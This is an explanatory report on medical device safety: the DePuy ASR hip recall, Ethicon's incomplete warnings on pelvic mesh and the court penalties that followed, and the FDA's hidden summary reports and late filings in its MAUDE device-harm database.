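When DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, it cited new data from the registry of England and Wales. The data showed that surgeons had revised about 12 percent of the resurfacing implants and 13 percent of the ASR XL implants within five years of implantation. DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) said that earlier data had shown the hip "performing in line with other devices in its class".

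That is hard to reconcile with the registries' findings. By 2007, the Australian registry had found that the ASR resurfacing implant's revision rate was more than twice that of other resurfacing implants. In the British registry's 2009 report, the rate was 7.5 percent after only three years. DePuy told Cohen that it had compared the ASR with other large metal-on-metal hips, but some of those were also failing early, and comparing a bad implant with other bad ones can make it look average. According to the legal site DangerousDrugs.us (2013), the Australian registry found a five-year revision rate of 9.3 percent among 4,406 ASR XLs, against 3.4 percent for other conventional hips. If every patient were followed for the full five years, that would mean about 410 revisions, compared with about 150 at the other hips' rate.

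In the fall of 2011, DePuy analysed how many patients had already had their ASR hips replaced and estimated that about 37 percent might need a replacement within five years, according to unsealed court documents (Meier, 2013). DePuy never published the estimate. That same year, the British registry projected that the ASR was failing in a third of the patients who had had it longest, and DePuy publicly disputed that figure.

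A DePuy spokeswoman replied that the internal analysis used "a small, limited set of data" that could not be generalized to all ASR patients. The company has also maintained that it recalled the hip when the British registry data changed. DePuy made the estimate a year after the recall, so it cannot show that the company knew of a 37 percent failure rate while it was still selling the hip. The recall may also have caused some of the rise, because it sent patients to be examined and probably led surgeons to revise hips they would otherwise have left alone. The estimate is more damaging to DePuy's public criticism of the British registry, because the company had reached a similar result from its own data. DePuy could have published the estimate along with its doubts. This would have been too late to prevent anyone from receiving an ASR, but it could have given patients who already had one a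 stronger reason to attend the yearly checks DePuy recommended.

An ASR case first reached a jury in 2013. The jury awarded Loren Kransky, a Montana patient, $8.3 million because the hip's design was defective, but it rejected his claim of failure to warn and did not find fraud or malice, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Kransky v. Depuy Orthopaedics* (2016). The verdict did not establish when DePuy knew enough to warn people, and the trial judge thought there was a genuine conflict in the evidence about when the company knew the hip was dangerous. Thousands of other claims later ended in a settlement.

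| | ASR hip |
|---|---|
| First internal record | By 2007 (wear tests and metal levels in blood) |
| Recognition | By May 2008, according to Australian minutes; 2010, by the company's account |
| Notice to regulators | Australia: September 2007, first from the registry. United States: individual reports from 2006, recall in August 2010 |
| Notice to surgeons | Advice on positioning from 2007; warning of high revision rates in smaller sizes in March 2010; recall in August 2010 |
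| Notice to patients | From August 2010, though many heard first from the media |
| Public disclosure | Registry reports from 2006; by the company in August 2010 |

The ASR's failure rate was public before DePuy conceded that it was a problem. But few patients read registry reports, and publication did not lead anyone to contact the patients.

### Why withdrawal took so long

The registry's work helped reduce use of the ASR in Australia before DePuy withdrew it there, and patients in Australia and New Zealand stopped receiving the hip about eight months before the worldwide recall. But the withdrawal came 27 months after the registry told the Australian regulator that the resurfacing version was an outlier. The registry can report its findings but has no power to take a product off the market.

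The regulator asked the registry to resend the 2007 data in February 2008, and its expert group did not review them until that May and June. The group then went almost 18 months without meeting. An official from the regulator told the Senate inquiry that the agency had been reviewing how it handled registry data, including whether the process was fair to manufacturers. When the group met again in December 2009, about 30 implants were waiting for review.

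Fairness was a legitimate concern. By 2011 the registry had identified 76 devices with high revision rates, and after review the regulator had removed only 15. Automatic withdrawal would probably have deprived surgeons of some useful implants. But the regulator could have treated people who already had an ASR differently from people still waiting for a hip. Removing an ASR meant another major operation, whereas a patient awaiting a first operation could easily have received a different implant. Cohen notes that Australian surgeons commonly used 72 combinations of hip components. A temporary halt on new ASR operations would have done those patients very little harm, even if the implant had later turned out to be sound.

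British regulators moved even more slowly. Nargol said that when he and Langton asked the MHRA to ban the ASR in April 2010, officials replied that they would be sued. The agency denied that legal threats would ever influence it. *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants Timeline* (2012), by New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, records that the MHRA issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips that April but told surgeons to stop implanting the ASR only after DePuy's recall.

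Patients fared worst. One Australian woman received a resurfacing implant in November 2008, more than a year after the registry had identified it as an outlier. She became ill, saw many doctors, and suspected the hip only after watching a television programme. The regulator could not have written to her, because it had no record of who had which implant. The Australian Orthopaedic Association argued that patients should hear about implant problems from their surgeons, because other routes would spread misinformation. Surgeons can give better advice than newspapers, but only after they recognize the problem. Robert Lugton's surgeon told him in June 2010 that the ASR had been withdrawn and had a failure rate of about 12 percent, but still blamed his continuing thigh and groin pain on his back. Lugton worked out from the internet that the implant was the more likely cause.

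Australia's regulator now has real-time access to registry data, and manufacturers can see daily updates on their own implants. A company would find it much harder today to claim that it learned of a high revision rate years after it appeared in the registry.

### American data and new rules

The United States had no working national joint registry while the ASR was on sale, so American surgeons relied largely on foreign data and on what they saw in their own patients. The American Joint Replacement Registry has since recorded 4.6 million hip and knee operations, according to *Highlights of the 2025 American Joint Replacement Registry Annual Report*. But participation is voluntary, and only 960 of the 1,200 institutions under contract sent in data. If a patient has a first operation at a participating hospital and a revision at one that doesn't participate, the failed implant can look like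 a success.

National registries elsewhere have a milder form of this problem. *The completeness of national hip and knee replacement registers* found that 14 registries typically captured 96.5 percent of first operations but only 88.5 percent of revisions. With those gaps, an implant that fails 10 percent of the time would appear to fail about 9 percent of the time.

Regulators eventually acted against metal-on-metal hips as a class. In March 2012 the British Hip Society advised surgeons to stop using those with bearings of 36 millimetres or more. *FDA Meeting on Hip Implants Recommends Against Use* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that an FDA panel recommended against metal-on-metal hips that June. In February 2016 the agency issued a final order requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which closed the 510(k) route that the ASR XL had used. Manufacturers had until May 18, 2016,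 to apply. The FDA has approved none, so nobody can legally market one in the United States. Surgeons had largely stopped using them by the time the order came.

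## What pelvic mesh makers left out of their warnings

Women who received pelvic mesh had often read the manufacturer's brochures beforehand, and their surgeons had the printed instructions packed with every device. Several companies sold the mesh, but the fullest record concerns Ethicon, because courts in California and Australia examined its internal documents. Both courts found that Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company like the maker of the ASR hip, knew of severe, lasting complications from the day it began selling mesh and left most of them out of what it told doctors and patients.

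### A hernia mesh in a new place

Surgeons used the mesh for two conditions. In stress urinary incontinence, a woman leaks urine when she coughs, laughs or exercises. In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, uterus or bowel drops into the vagina or out of it. Both can be distressing, but neither is life-threatening. Other treatments include exercises, removable supports and surgery that uses only stitches. A woman choosing between mesh and these treatments would want to know the worst harm each could cause.

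Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon launched its first incontinence sling, the TVT, in 1998. The sling is a strip of plastic netting that sits under the urethra and presses it closed when the patient coughs. From 2002 the company also sold larger pieces of mesh, including a kit called Prolift, to hold up prolapsed organs. According to the San Diego County Superior Court's *Statement of Decision*, issued in 2020 after California's attorney general sued, the slings used the same heavyweight mesh that Johnson & Johnson had developed for hernias in 1974, cut to a different shape.

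In the United States these products, like the ASR XL hip, qualified for 510(k) clearance because they were similar to older devices. Ethicon began selling its Prolift kit in 2005 without first seeking even this clearance. The FDA found out in late 2007 and told Ethicon to stop selling the kit until it was cleared, but Ethicon continued. Australia's regulator registered eight of Ethicon's nine mesh devices on proof that they bore the European CE mark, which the manufacturer itself applies. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Gill v Ethicon Sàrl & Ors (No 5)* (2019) that none of the nine had met all the requirements for that mark.

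Similarity to hernia mesh was weak evidence that a mesh would be safe in the pelvis. Hernia mesh lies flat against the abdominal wall under little tension, while the pelvic floor moves and strains, and the vagina is full of bacteria. In 2005, Ethicon advertised Prolift's mesh as specially designed for placement through the vagina, but its director of risk management objected in an email that "we pulled a mesh out of our existing bag of tricks".

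The harm comes from the same process that makes the mesh work. Scar tissue grows through the holes in the netting and anchors it, but the inflammation that produces the scar lasts as long as the mesh stays in the body. In some women the scar tissue contracts, which can narrow the vagina and cause chronic pain and pain during sex. The mesh can also wear through the vaginal wall or into the bladder, sometimes years later. Ann Sanders, one of the three women who led the Australian case, was very happy with her sling from 2001 until 2007, when it began to hurt. The mesh is difficult to remove because the scar tissue holds it in place. Michael Margolis, a surgeon who has removed mesh from about 600 women, compared the operation to pulling the steel bars out of a concrete sidewalk while trying not to damage the concrete.

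Margolis sees only women with mesh complications, so his experience shows how bad they can be but not how common they are. Justice Anna Katzmann, who tried the Australian case, reviewed the published studies and concluded that several complications were not uncommon and some were common. Rates were highest for the prolapse kits, which used far more mesh. Rates were lower for slings, though one of Ethicon's own experts in California accepted that as many as 21 percent of women might develop new urinary urgency after a TVT.

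### What Ethicon knew at launch

Ethicon's medical directors testified about what the company knew and when, whereas it is hard to say when Guidant and DePuy understood what their records meant. Piet Hinoul, Ethicon's head of medical affairs, admitted under cross-examination in Australia that the company had known since it first sold each device that the device could cause every complication the women alleged, including chronic pain that could be "life altering". Another medical director, Martin Weisberg, testified that the warnings Ethicon added to its sling instructions in 2015 described risks it had known about in 1998, and that the company could have included those warnings then.

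Hinoul maintained that many of the complications were rare, but Ethicon had done little to find out how often they happened. Katzmann found that it had run no adequate clinical trials before launch and did not write its first post-market report on the TVT for at least ten years. Staff sometimes copied text from one report into another. In 2006 a marketing employee asked about setting up a registry for Prolift. A medical director replied that if competitors kept no registries, Ethicon's complication data "may appear increasingly accurate but with decreasing appeal". He was right that a company looks worse if it alone counts its failures, which is a good reason to require every company to count them.

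Other emails are about what to tell doctors. In 2000 marketing staff decided not to share techniques for removing a TVT, because that would suggest some women might need one removed. The marketing director, Laura Angelini, wrote, "I do not want to dig my own grave!" Just before Prolift went on sale in 2005, a medical director, Axel Arnaud, proposed a warning that the mesh could distort the vagina and interfere with sex. The project leader replied that the company had already printed the instructions for the launch. Reprinting them would have cost very little, but Ethicon never added the warning.

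Meng Chen, the doctor in charge of monitoring complaints, tried again in late 2008. She reviewed 20,000 to 30,000 complaints in eight years, and about a third concerned mesh, although only nine of Ethicon's 200 to 300 products were pelvic mesh. That share is not a failure rate. Chen objected to the wording of the instructions, which described the body's reaction to the mesh as "transitory". She told a colleague that what patients reported was "not 'transitory' at all". She also noted that patients felt they had not been properly warned before surgery, and suggested that updated instructions would help doctors warn them. She organized a meeting, but Ethicon kept the wording until 2015, when Canada's regulator asked for changes.

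### How a true warning can mislead

Some of what Ethicon wrote was false, such as its claim that the mesh did not degrade in the body. Much of the rest was true but incomplete, and the judges explained in detail why that was inadequate.

A warning can mention only the mild form of a harm. Ethicon's warnings for some of its slings listed "transient leg pain lasting 24-48 hours". Some women did have this, but Ethicon also knew of chronic leg and groin pain and did not list it. A surgeon reading the list would reasonably assume that the company had considered leg pain and found it to be brief, so this partial warning was probably worse than none.

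A warning can also mislead readers about the cause of a harm. In 2015 Ethicon added the sentence "As with all surgical procedures, there is a risk of infection". Katzmann found that this played down the danger, because readers would think the risk was no higher than in any other operation, would not realize that the mesh itself could cause infection, and would not expect an infection years later. A surgeon who attributes a patient's pain to the operation may also wait for it to pass or blame their own technique, when the mesh is still causing it.

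A warning that mentions a remedy can still mislead. After 2015, Ethicon told doctors that women might need further surgery and that surgeons might have to remove the mesh. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that this implied that surgeons could remove the mesh and that removal would cure the problem, neither of which was always true.

The omissions were more serious because Ethicon presented its lists as complete, so leaving out a risk amounted to saying it did not exist. A 2008 TVT brochure ended its short section on risks by referring women to the attached product information "for a complete description of risks". The attachment covered bleeding, infection and short-lived pain, but not chronic pain, erosion or pain during sex.

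Ethicon's statistics had a similar flaw. Its advertisements put "over 1 million women treated" next to a survey result that 97 percent of women would recommend the procedure to a friend, but the survey covered a different and much smaller group. The long-term studies featured in most advertising for the TVT sling followed only 90 of the 131 women in the original trial. Johnson & Johnson's contract with the sling's inventor had made a $400,000 payment depend on favourable results.

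### How California reached $344 million

California sued under two consumer-protection laws, one against unfair competition and one against false advertising. The state had to show that the material was likely to deceive the people it was meant for, but not that any particular woman had read a brochure, believed it or suffered an injury. California thus avoided the problem that had defeated Guidant's patients, who asked for restitution but could not connect a particular false statement with a particular injury. Suing under these laws also meant that the penalty would go to the government, not to injured women.

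The trial judge, Eddie Sturgeon, counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation. He found 153,351 violations of the unfair-competition law and 121,844 of the other law. The largest groups under the unfair-competition law were 41,277 pieces of printed marketing that sales representatives had ordered, 35,343 sets of instructions and 29,011 visits to Ethicon's website. The totals differ mainly because the state could count violations from October 2008 under that law but only from October 2009 under the other. A leaflet supplied in 2010 therefore counted as a violation of both laws, while one supplied in early 2009 counted only under the unfair-competition law.

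The maximum for each violation was $2,500. The state asked for the maximum, and Sturgeon imposed half:

(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

He called the misconduct grave and noted that it had lasted 17 years. The total was about 0.5% of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth.

Ethicon wanted violations counted differently, such as one per day. At Sturgeon's rate, it would have paid less than $10 million for one violation a day under each law for ten years. The appeal court kept his method because Ethicon had aimed its material at a narrow audience of surgeons and likely patients, whereas most readers of a newspaper may skip an ad.

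The court struck out just under $42 million in penalties for sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, reducing the total to $302,037,500. Sturgeon had reasoned that Ethicon trained its sales staff to repeat the misleading printed messages, so each conversation must have contained one. The appeal judges found no evidence of what anyone had said, and the state's own accountant did not know whether mesh had come up at the meals. The decision was fair, since a court should not punish a conversation whose content nobody can establish, but it gives companies a reason to make their boldest claims aloud. The court said spoken deception breaks the same laws, but a prosecutor would need a witness or a recording for each conversation.

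### The Australian judgment

In November 2019, Katzmann found that all nine devices had a safety defect and that Ethicon and its Australian affiliate had misled doctors and patients. She also found the companies negligent, both in their warnings and in failing to test the devices properly before sale and study them afterwards. She described Ethicon's risk assessments as largely a box-ticking exercise and said it had ignored some complaints.

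The three women received about A$2.6 million between them. The companies appealed on 17 grounds, and three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal in March 2021 in *Ethicon Sàrl v Gill*. In a later order, the court stated that the misleading marketing had run from the first Australian sale, in 1999, to July 2017.

The two courts differed on whether to order new warnings. Katzmann ordered them in 2020 for the four slings still on sale, after the hearing reported in the Federal Court of Australia's *Gill v Ethicon Sàrl (No 6)* (2020). Sturgeon declined because Ethicon had already improved its instructions, had agreed to further changes in a settlement with other states, and might break federal law if it altered its labels without the FDA's approval. He also thought doctors could now learn about the risks elsewhere, though he had just ruled that the instructions were still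 misleading.

### Did surgeons already know?

After the 2019 judgment, Ethicon said it had "acted ethically and responsibly" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Its main defence in both countries was that surgeons already knew the risks. The company argued that surgeons learn about them from training, journals and their own patients, and hardly look at the instructions. Hinoul told the California court that surgeons throw the instructions in the garbage.

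This argument has some merit. Specialists who operate on the pelvis every week know much that no leaflet contains, and some doctors testified that they did not read the list of side effects. But Hinoul had testified earlier that a surgeon should be able to rely on the instructions alone. General gynaecologists, who are usually less familiar with the research, also implanted the mesh. They also could not count on learning from their own results, because women with complications do not always go back to the surgeon who operated on them.

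Ethicon's own experts did the most to undermine the argument that surgeons already knew the risks. They testified that mesh posed no additional dangers beyond exposure and erosion, while three of Ethicon's medical directors wrote in an internal memorandum that it caused chronic inflammation that could lead to shrinkage, pelvic pain and painful sex. If leading specialists did not accept that these risks existed, an ordinary surgeon could hardly have known about them. The experts' opinions may also have been influenced by their work for mesh manufacturers, which had paid one of them between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

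Surgeons could not count on the journals either. In 2010 Hinoul asked a researcher whose study Ethicon had funded to remove the mention of painful sex from the abstract, explaining that the abstract "will be the only thing most surgeons read". The abstract published the next year did not mention painful sex.

Ethicon also argued that mesh had helped many women, which is a stronger point, especially for the slings. In 2013 the FDA said the safety and effectiveness of the standard type of sling were well established in trials lasting up to a year, but that there were fewer long-term studies. The Australian appeal judges accepted that the devices had worked for many women, "perhaps a majority", according to SBS's *Thousands of women awarded compensation after Johnson & Johnson loses pelvic mesh*. They still ruled against Ethicon, because any woman who received one risked severe complications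 and had not been properly warned. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons concludes that a risky product can stay on sale, and even be the product of choice, if its maker gives appropriate warnings.

That seems right for the slings. A woman whose incontinence badly restricts her life might accept a small chance of lasting pain, while a woman with milder symptoms might refuse it. The benefits are a reason to keep offering the slings, but they don't justify hiding the risks. The prolapse kits are harder to defend. Katzmann thought they were suitable only for clinical trials, with proper warnings.

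### Telling the regulator, the doctor and the patient

While reviewing Ethicon's Prolift mesh kit for clearance, the FDA called the draft instructions inadequate and gave Ethicon a list of complications to add. Ethicon added most of them, and later argued that the FDA had in effect written the instructions and so had approved them. The California appeal court replied that clearance does not certify a device's warnings as complete. The FDA could work only with the information it had, and Ethicon knew more. In a public notice about mesh in October 2008, the FDA called complications "rare" and did not mention that mesh could contract or that surgeons might be unable to remove it.

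Even so, doctors learned more from the notice than they had from Ethicon. The company's president instructed sales staff not to mention the notice to doctors. If a doctor asked about it, they were to say, falsely, that the complications were known risks already included in the labelling. In 2011 the FDA announced that serious complications of prolapse mesh were "not rare". Consultants whom Ethicon had paid then wrote an article disputing the agency's conclusions, and the company trained its sales staff to share it. A regulator's warning may have little effect if doctors get monthly visits from the company's representatives but none from the regulator.

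Doctors can't pass on a warning that the manufacturer withheld. This weakens Ethicon's argument that a brochure could not have misled anyone for long because doctors must explain an operation's risks and obtain consent. Some women also made up their minds before they saw a surgeon. Jo Huskey, an athletic woman with incontinence, picked up a TVT brochure in her doctor's office. It featured the Olympic speed skater Bonnie Blair and promised a 30-minute procedure. "The rest sold me," she testified. She had the operation and was left with chronic pain that ended her working life. By the time a patient like her discusses consent, she has already decided, and the doctor would have to change her mind using the same incomplete list of risks.

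| | Ethicon's pelvic mesh |
|---|---|
| First internal record | By 1998 for the slings; by launch for each later device |
| Recognition | The same dates, according to Ethicon's medical directors |
| Notice to regulators | Incomplete; by 2008 the FDA knew enough to issue its own notice |
| Notice to doctors | Partial from 1998; fuller in 2015, though both courts found it still inadequate |
| Notice to patients | Partial, in brochures that left out the most severe risks |
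| Public disclosure | October 2008, by the FDA |

### What campaigns and inquiries changed

In 2012 the FDA ordered Ethicon to study the safety of five of its devices, including all four of its prolapse devices. Ethicon stopped selling four of the five and relabelled the fifth for insertion through the abdomen. This protected future patients, but women who already had the mesh did not get the studies that might have shown them what to expect. Other manufacturers kept selling prolapse mesh for insertion through the vagina until April 2019, when the FDA decided that nobody had shown it to be safe and effective and ordered them to stop. The order did not cover incontinence slings.

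In Australia, women's complaints led to a Senate inquiry, which found in 2018 that those suffering after mesh surgery had been "ignored" and "treated appallingly", according to The New Daily (2021). The inquiry also called for doctors to be required to report harms. At the time, the law required manufacturers and suppliers to report them, while hospitals and doctors did so voluntarily. Since March 2026, Australian hospitals have had to report serious harms from medical devices to the regulator. This should make problems less likely to stay hidden because of a weak complaints department, though hospitals can report only the harms their staff recognize as caused by a device.

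British campaigners won a pause in the use of slings in 2018 and a wider review led by Baroness Cumberlege. Her report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), covered mesh and two drugs, and described a health system that had failed to listen to women. She recommended an independent Patient Safety Commissioner, a permanent redress agency and payment schemes for those harmed. The government created the commissioner's post, which Henrietta Hughes took up in 2022, but rejected the agency. The commissioner can demand information and make recommendations but cannot award money. In February 2024 Hughes recommended initial payments of £20,000 to women harmed by mesh in England, but a year later the government had not decided whether to pay.

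Australian women have won more through the courts. The High Court refused to hear Ethicon's final appeal in November 2021, a decision that protected more than 11,000 women, according to Shine Lawyers' *Mesh class action victory* (2021). In March 2023 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$300 million, "albeit with reservations", according to Barry Nilsson's *Not fit for purpose*. Divided equally among 11,000 women, that is about A$27,000 each before legal costs. The smallest award to the three women who went to trial was A$555,555, though some of the others will have had milder injuries. Kathryn Gill, who received the largest award, had her operation in January 2007, more than 14 years before the last appeal failed.

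## The US database of device harms and the reports kept out of it

In 2017, eight makers of pelvic mesh reported nearly 12,000 injuries to the FDA. MAUDE, the agency's public database of adverse-event reports, did not list those injuries individually, because the FDA let a maker file one public entry covering as many as 1,175 injuries and send the details privately in a spreadsheet. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed this and several similar arrangements in March 2019. Many of the surgeons, engineers and researchers who search MAUDE for signs of dangerous devices did not know that anything was missing.

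### How an event becomes a record

Suppose an infusion pump stops in the middle of a dose. A nurse notices in time, and the next day she mentions it to the manufacturer's sales representative. Her remark is a complaint under FDA rules, which cover any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device is deficient. The representative should forward it to the complaints unit, but the company's awareness date is the day he heard it, even if he forgets to pass it on.

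The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report, under the rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the online Code of Federal Regulations. It must investigate the cause, but it can't delay the report while it does so. The report includes whatever the manufacturer knows or could learn by asking the hospital and testing the pump, and explains any gaps. If the manufacturer finds out more later, it sends a supplement. MAUDE sorts reports into deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and this one would be a malfunction.

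The deadline shortens to five working days when the company learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The company may learn this from a trend in its own figures. The code's separate rule on five-day reports also lets the FDA demand them for every later event of the same kind.

Hospitals have narrower duties. Within ten working days, they must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. They need not report malfunctions, so the FDA will probably hear about the nurse's pump only if the manufacturer reports it.

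In 1990, Congress passed a law requiring hospitals to report device harms, after the FDA learned too late about several dangerous devices. The best known was the Björk-Shiley heart valve, in which a metal strut could snap and kill the patient. The requirement took effect in November 1991, and in 1992 Congress adopted a single definition of serious injury for everyone who had to report, according to the FDA. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that scandals over under-reporting had also led to criminal penalties for device companies.

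A later reform made it easier to tell which product a report concerned. Manufacturers now print a unique code on a device's label. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in 2019 that the public list of these codes held more than 2 million records (Shuren, in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*). If a hospital stores the code in each patient's file, it can find everyone who has a recalled model, which Australia's regulator could not do for people with the ASR hip.

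### Faults that hurt nobody

The pump harmed nobody, but the manufacturer must report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The FDA presumes that any malfunction will recur, so the company can only dispute how much harm a recurrence could do.

The FDA considers a malfunction "likely" to cause death or serious injury, and therefore reportable, if the chance is more than remote. A fault that meets this test is reportable even if a technician repairs it during routine service. Once a fault has killed or seriously injured someone, the company must report every further instance until two years pass without another death or serious injury, or until it has data showing that the risk is remote.

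A company is exempt from reporting if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to do serious harm. The company must keep that person's reasoning on file. It also does not have to report a user's mistake that led to no death or serious injury, provided nothing was wrong with the device. These exceptions leave much to the company's judgement, but an FDA inspector can later read the file and disagree.

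Most reports in MAUDE describe malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. These included about 2.87 million malfunction reports and 13,587 death reports, or 211 malfunction reports for every death report. Many of those malfunctions would rarely kill anyone, so the ratio does not mean that 211 warnings come before each death. Still, a regulator that collected only death reports would have far less evidence for finding faulty devices.

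### A scheme to cut paperwork

The FDA was soon receiving thousands of reports a month, with about 15 people to review them. Many were so alike that Kessler called reading them one at a time "mind-numbing". He proposed letting manufacturers apply for an exemption. Exempt companies would instead send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers would scan for new problems and sudden increases. These companies still had to report deaths to MAUDE, with a narrow exception for some older heart valves.

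The FDA called this alternative summary reporting. It granted 108 exemptions from 1997 onward, according to Shuren. At first the exemptions covered only a few devices and the FDA published the list, but it later stopped. Kessler said he did not know why.

Surgical staplers were an early choice because they malfunctioned so often. A stapler cuts tissue and seals the edges, and if it fails to seal a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE and "there was nothing". More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

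In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while manufacturers sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary programme. The public could see fewer than one in 100 of these reports. Robert Califf, who led the FDA for part of that year, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. Neither had the device specialists at the ECRI Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals on safety.

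The exemptions also made comparisons between manufacturers unfair. Medtronic, the market leader in staplers, used exemptions until July 2017, while Ethicon, its main rival, said it had not. A surgeon who looked up both companies in MAUDE would have compared Ethicon's full count with only the reports Medtronic still filed publicly. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said sales representatives could print out the public reports and leave out those filed under an exemption. One of Ethicon's medical directors had raised the same worry about a mesh registry.

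Ending an exemption could make a product suddenly look dangerous even if it had become no worse. Medtronic's public reports on its staples (not its staplers) rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the company had lost the exemption.

The FDA created other exemptions. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot filed one public report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Edwards Lifesciences learned from a registry of more than 1,800 deaths among patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve, and used another exemption to summarize them. The company said this avoided duplicate reports from several sources. Double counting is a real risk, particularly when a registry removes patients' names, but the FDA could have reduced it without keeping almost all the detail from the public.

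### The reports come out

In 2017 the FDA began to require a companion report in MAUDE that gave the total number of events in each quarterly summary. The agency still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through these summaries in the first nine months of 2018, according to *FDA to end alternative summary reporting* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA formally ended the programme in June 2019, three months after the KFF Health News investigation. It revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers, and these covered dental implants, pacemaker electrodes and implanted defibrillators. The agency was still accepting summaries on defibrillators, the kind of device at the centre of the Guidant case, 14 years after that scandal broke.

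The FDA also published two decades of summary data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* found 5.7 million incidents, counting each report number only once. *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), put the figure above 6 million and estimated that the release roughly doubled the public record.

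Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million of the incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million. Breast implants accounted for nearly half a million, most often because of ruptures, and staplers for more than 66,000. The reports also included 176 deaths. About two-thirds were allowed under the heart-valve exception, but 59 were ineligible, and manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight of those in later summaries. The FDA correctly pointed out that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 percent of the reports, but it had justified the programme partly by saying that deaths would stay in public view.

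### Well known to whom?

The FDA argued that these events were "well-known and well-documented", and that product labels often described them already. Summaries let its reviewers spend their time on new dangers. Much of this is persuasive, because millions of people use a glucose meter several times a day, and reading a separate report on every dead battery would waste an expert's time. The agency also had the information, even if the public did not.

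A surgeon can know that staplers sometimes misfire without knowing how often, or whether one brand is worse than another. The summary programme kept reports that might have prompted someone to ask out of the database. Ethicon's leaflets showed that a label listing a risk is no substitute for these reports, because it need not show when the problem is getting worse.

The FDA also didn't make full use of the reports that only it could see. It had held stapler summaries since 2001, and in 2004 one of its officials, S. Lori Brown, published an article on stapler injuries and deaths. Yet the agency began a review of stapler safety only after the 2019 investigation, and it later reclassified the devices to increase oversight. The timing suggests that the agency needed outside pressure, though it doesn't prove that publishing the summaries earlier would have brought earlier action.

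Publishing the old data could not fully solve the problem, because the files did not include what had happened to the patients. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who now analyses device reports, therefore could not use them to look for cancers linked to breast implants.

A successor programme still lets manufacturers summarize malfunctions every quarter. It improves on the original by excluding deaths and serious injuries and by including the summaries in MAUDE. But more than 5,600 types of device qualify, 87 percent of the total, and a single entry can represent 156 events, so counting entries without reading them gives the wrong number of events.

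### Late reports

Even a report that belongs in MAUDE can arrive too late to be useful. Everhart and colleagues examined 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers, comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from notice to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
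| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid date | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* said more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure includes every report without a usable date, some of which were probably on time. About 600,000 reports were definitely late by the manufacturers' own dates, or 16 percent of those that can be checked. Two-thirds of these late reports took more than six months.

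Companies seem to report deaths faster than other events. About 7 percent of death reports were known to be late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those for low-risk devices.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a typical company reports. This concentration suggests that most manufacturers can meet the deadline, and that the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

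BD, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, not from delayed customer complaints. The company did the review after an inspection in March 2020. This does not excuse the delay, because under FDA rules the reporting period begins when an employee records a reportable fault. Of the five dates, BD already had the first internal record but may not have reached recognition until it searched its files.

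BD's explanation also shows a weakness in the statistics. A company that searches its old records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Everhart and colleagues suggested that the FDA could publish a list of manufacturers or devices with several late reports, alongside warning letters and firmer enforcement. The list would need to separate late reports that a company found and volunteered from those it knew about but delayed reporting, because otherwise it would discourage companies from searching their records.

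Another limitation is that manufacturers supply the dates. If a complaints unit enters the day it opened a file instead of the day a sales representative heard about the problem, a late report will look on time. Unreported events do not appear at all. Outsiders also cannot check whether companies meet the five-day deadline, because MAUDE does not mark which reports fall under it. The researchers could not establish why reports were late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

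Because of these gaps, MAUDE is most useful for finding problems to investigate. Several similar reports can show that a kind of failure exists, and a sudden rise in reports is worth investigating if the reporting rules have not changed. Totals are much harder to interpret. ICIJ linked nearly 83,000 deaths to devices in 5.4 million MAUDE reports, but a report requires only a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed, so the figure is not a count of deaths caused by devices.

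### Medical devices that contain AI

The FDA had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices with AI functions by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Radiologists use some of them to enhance scans and measure tumours. Manufacturers report problems with these devices on the same form they use to report a broken pump.

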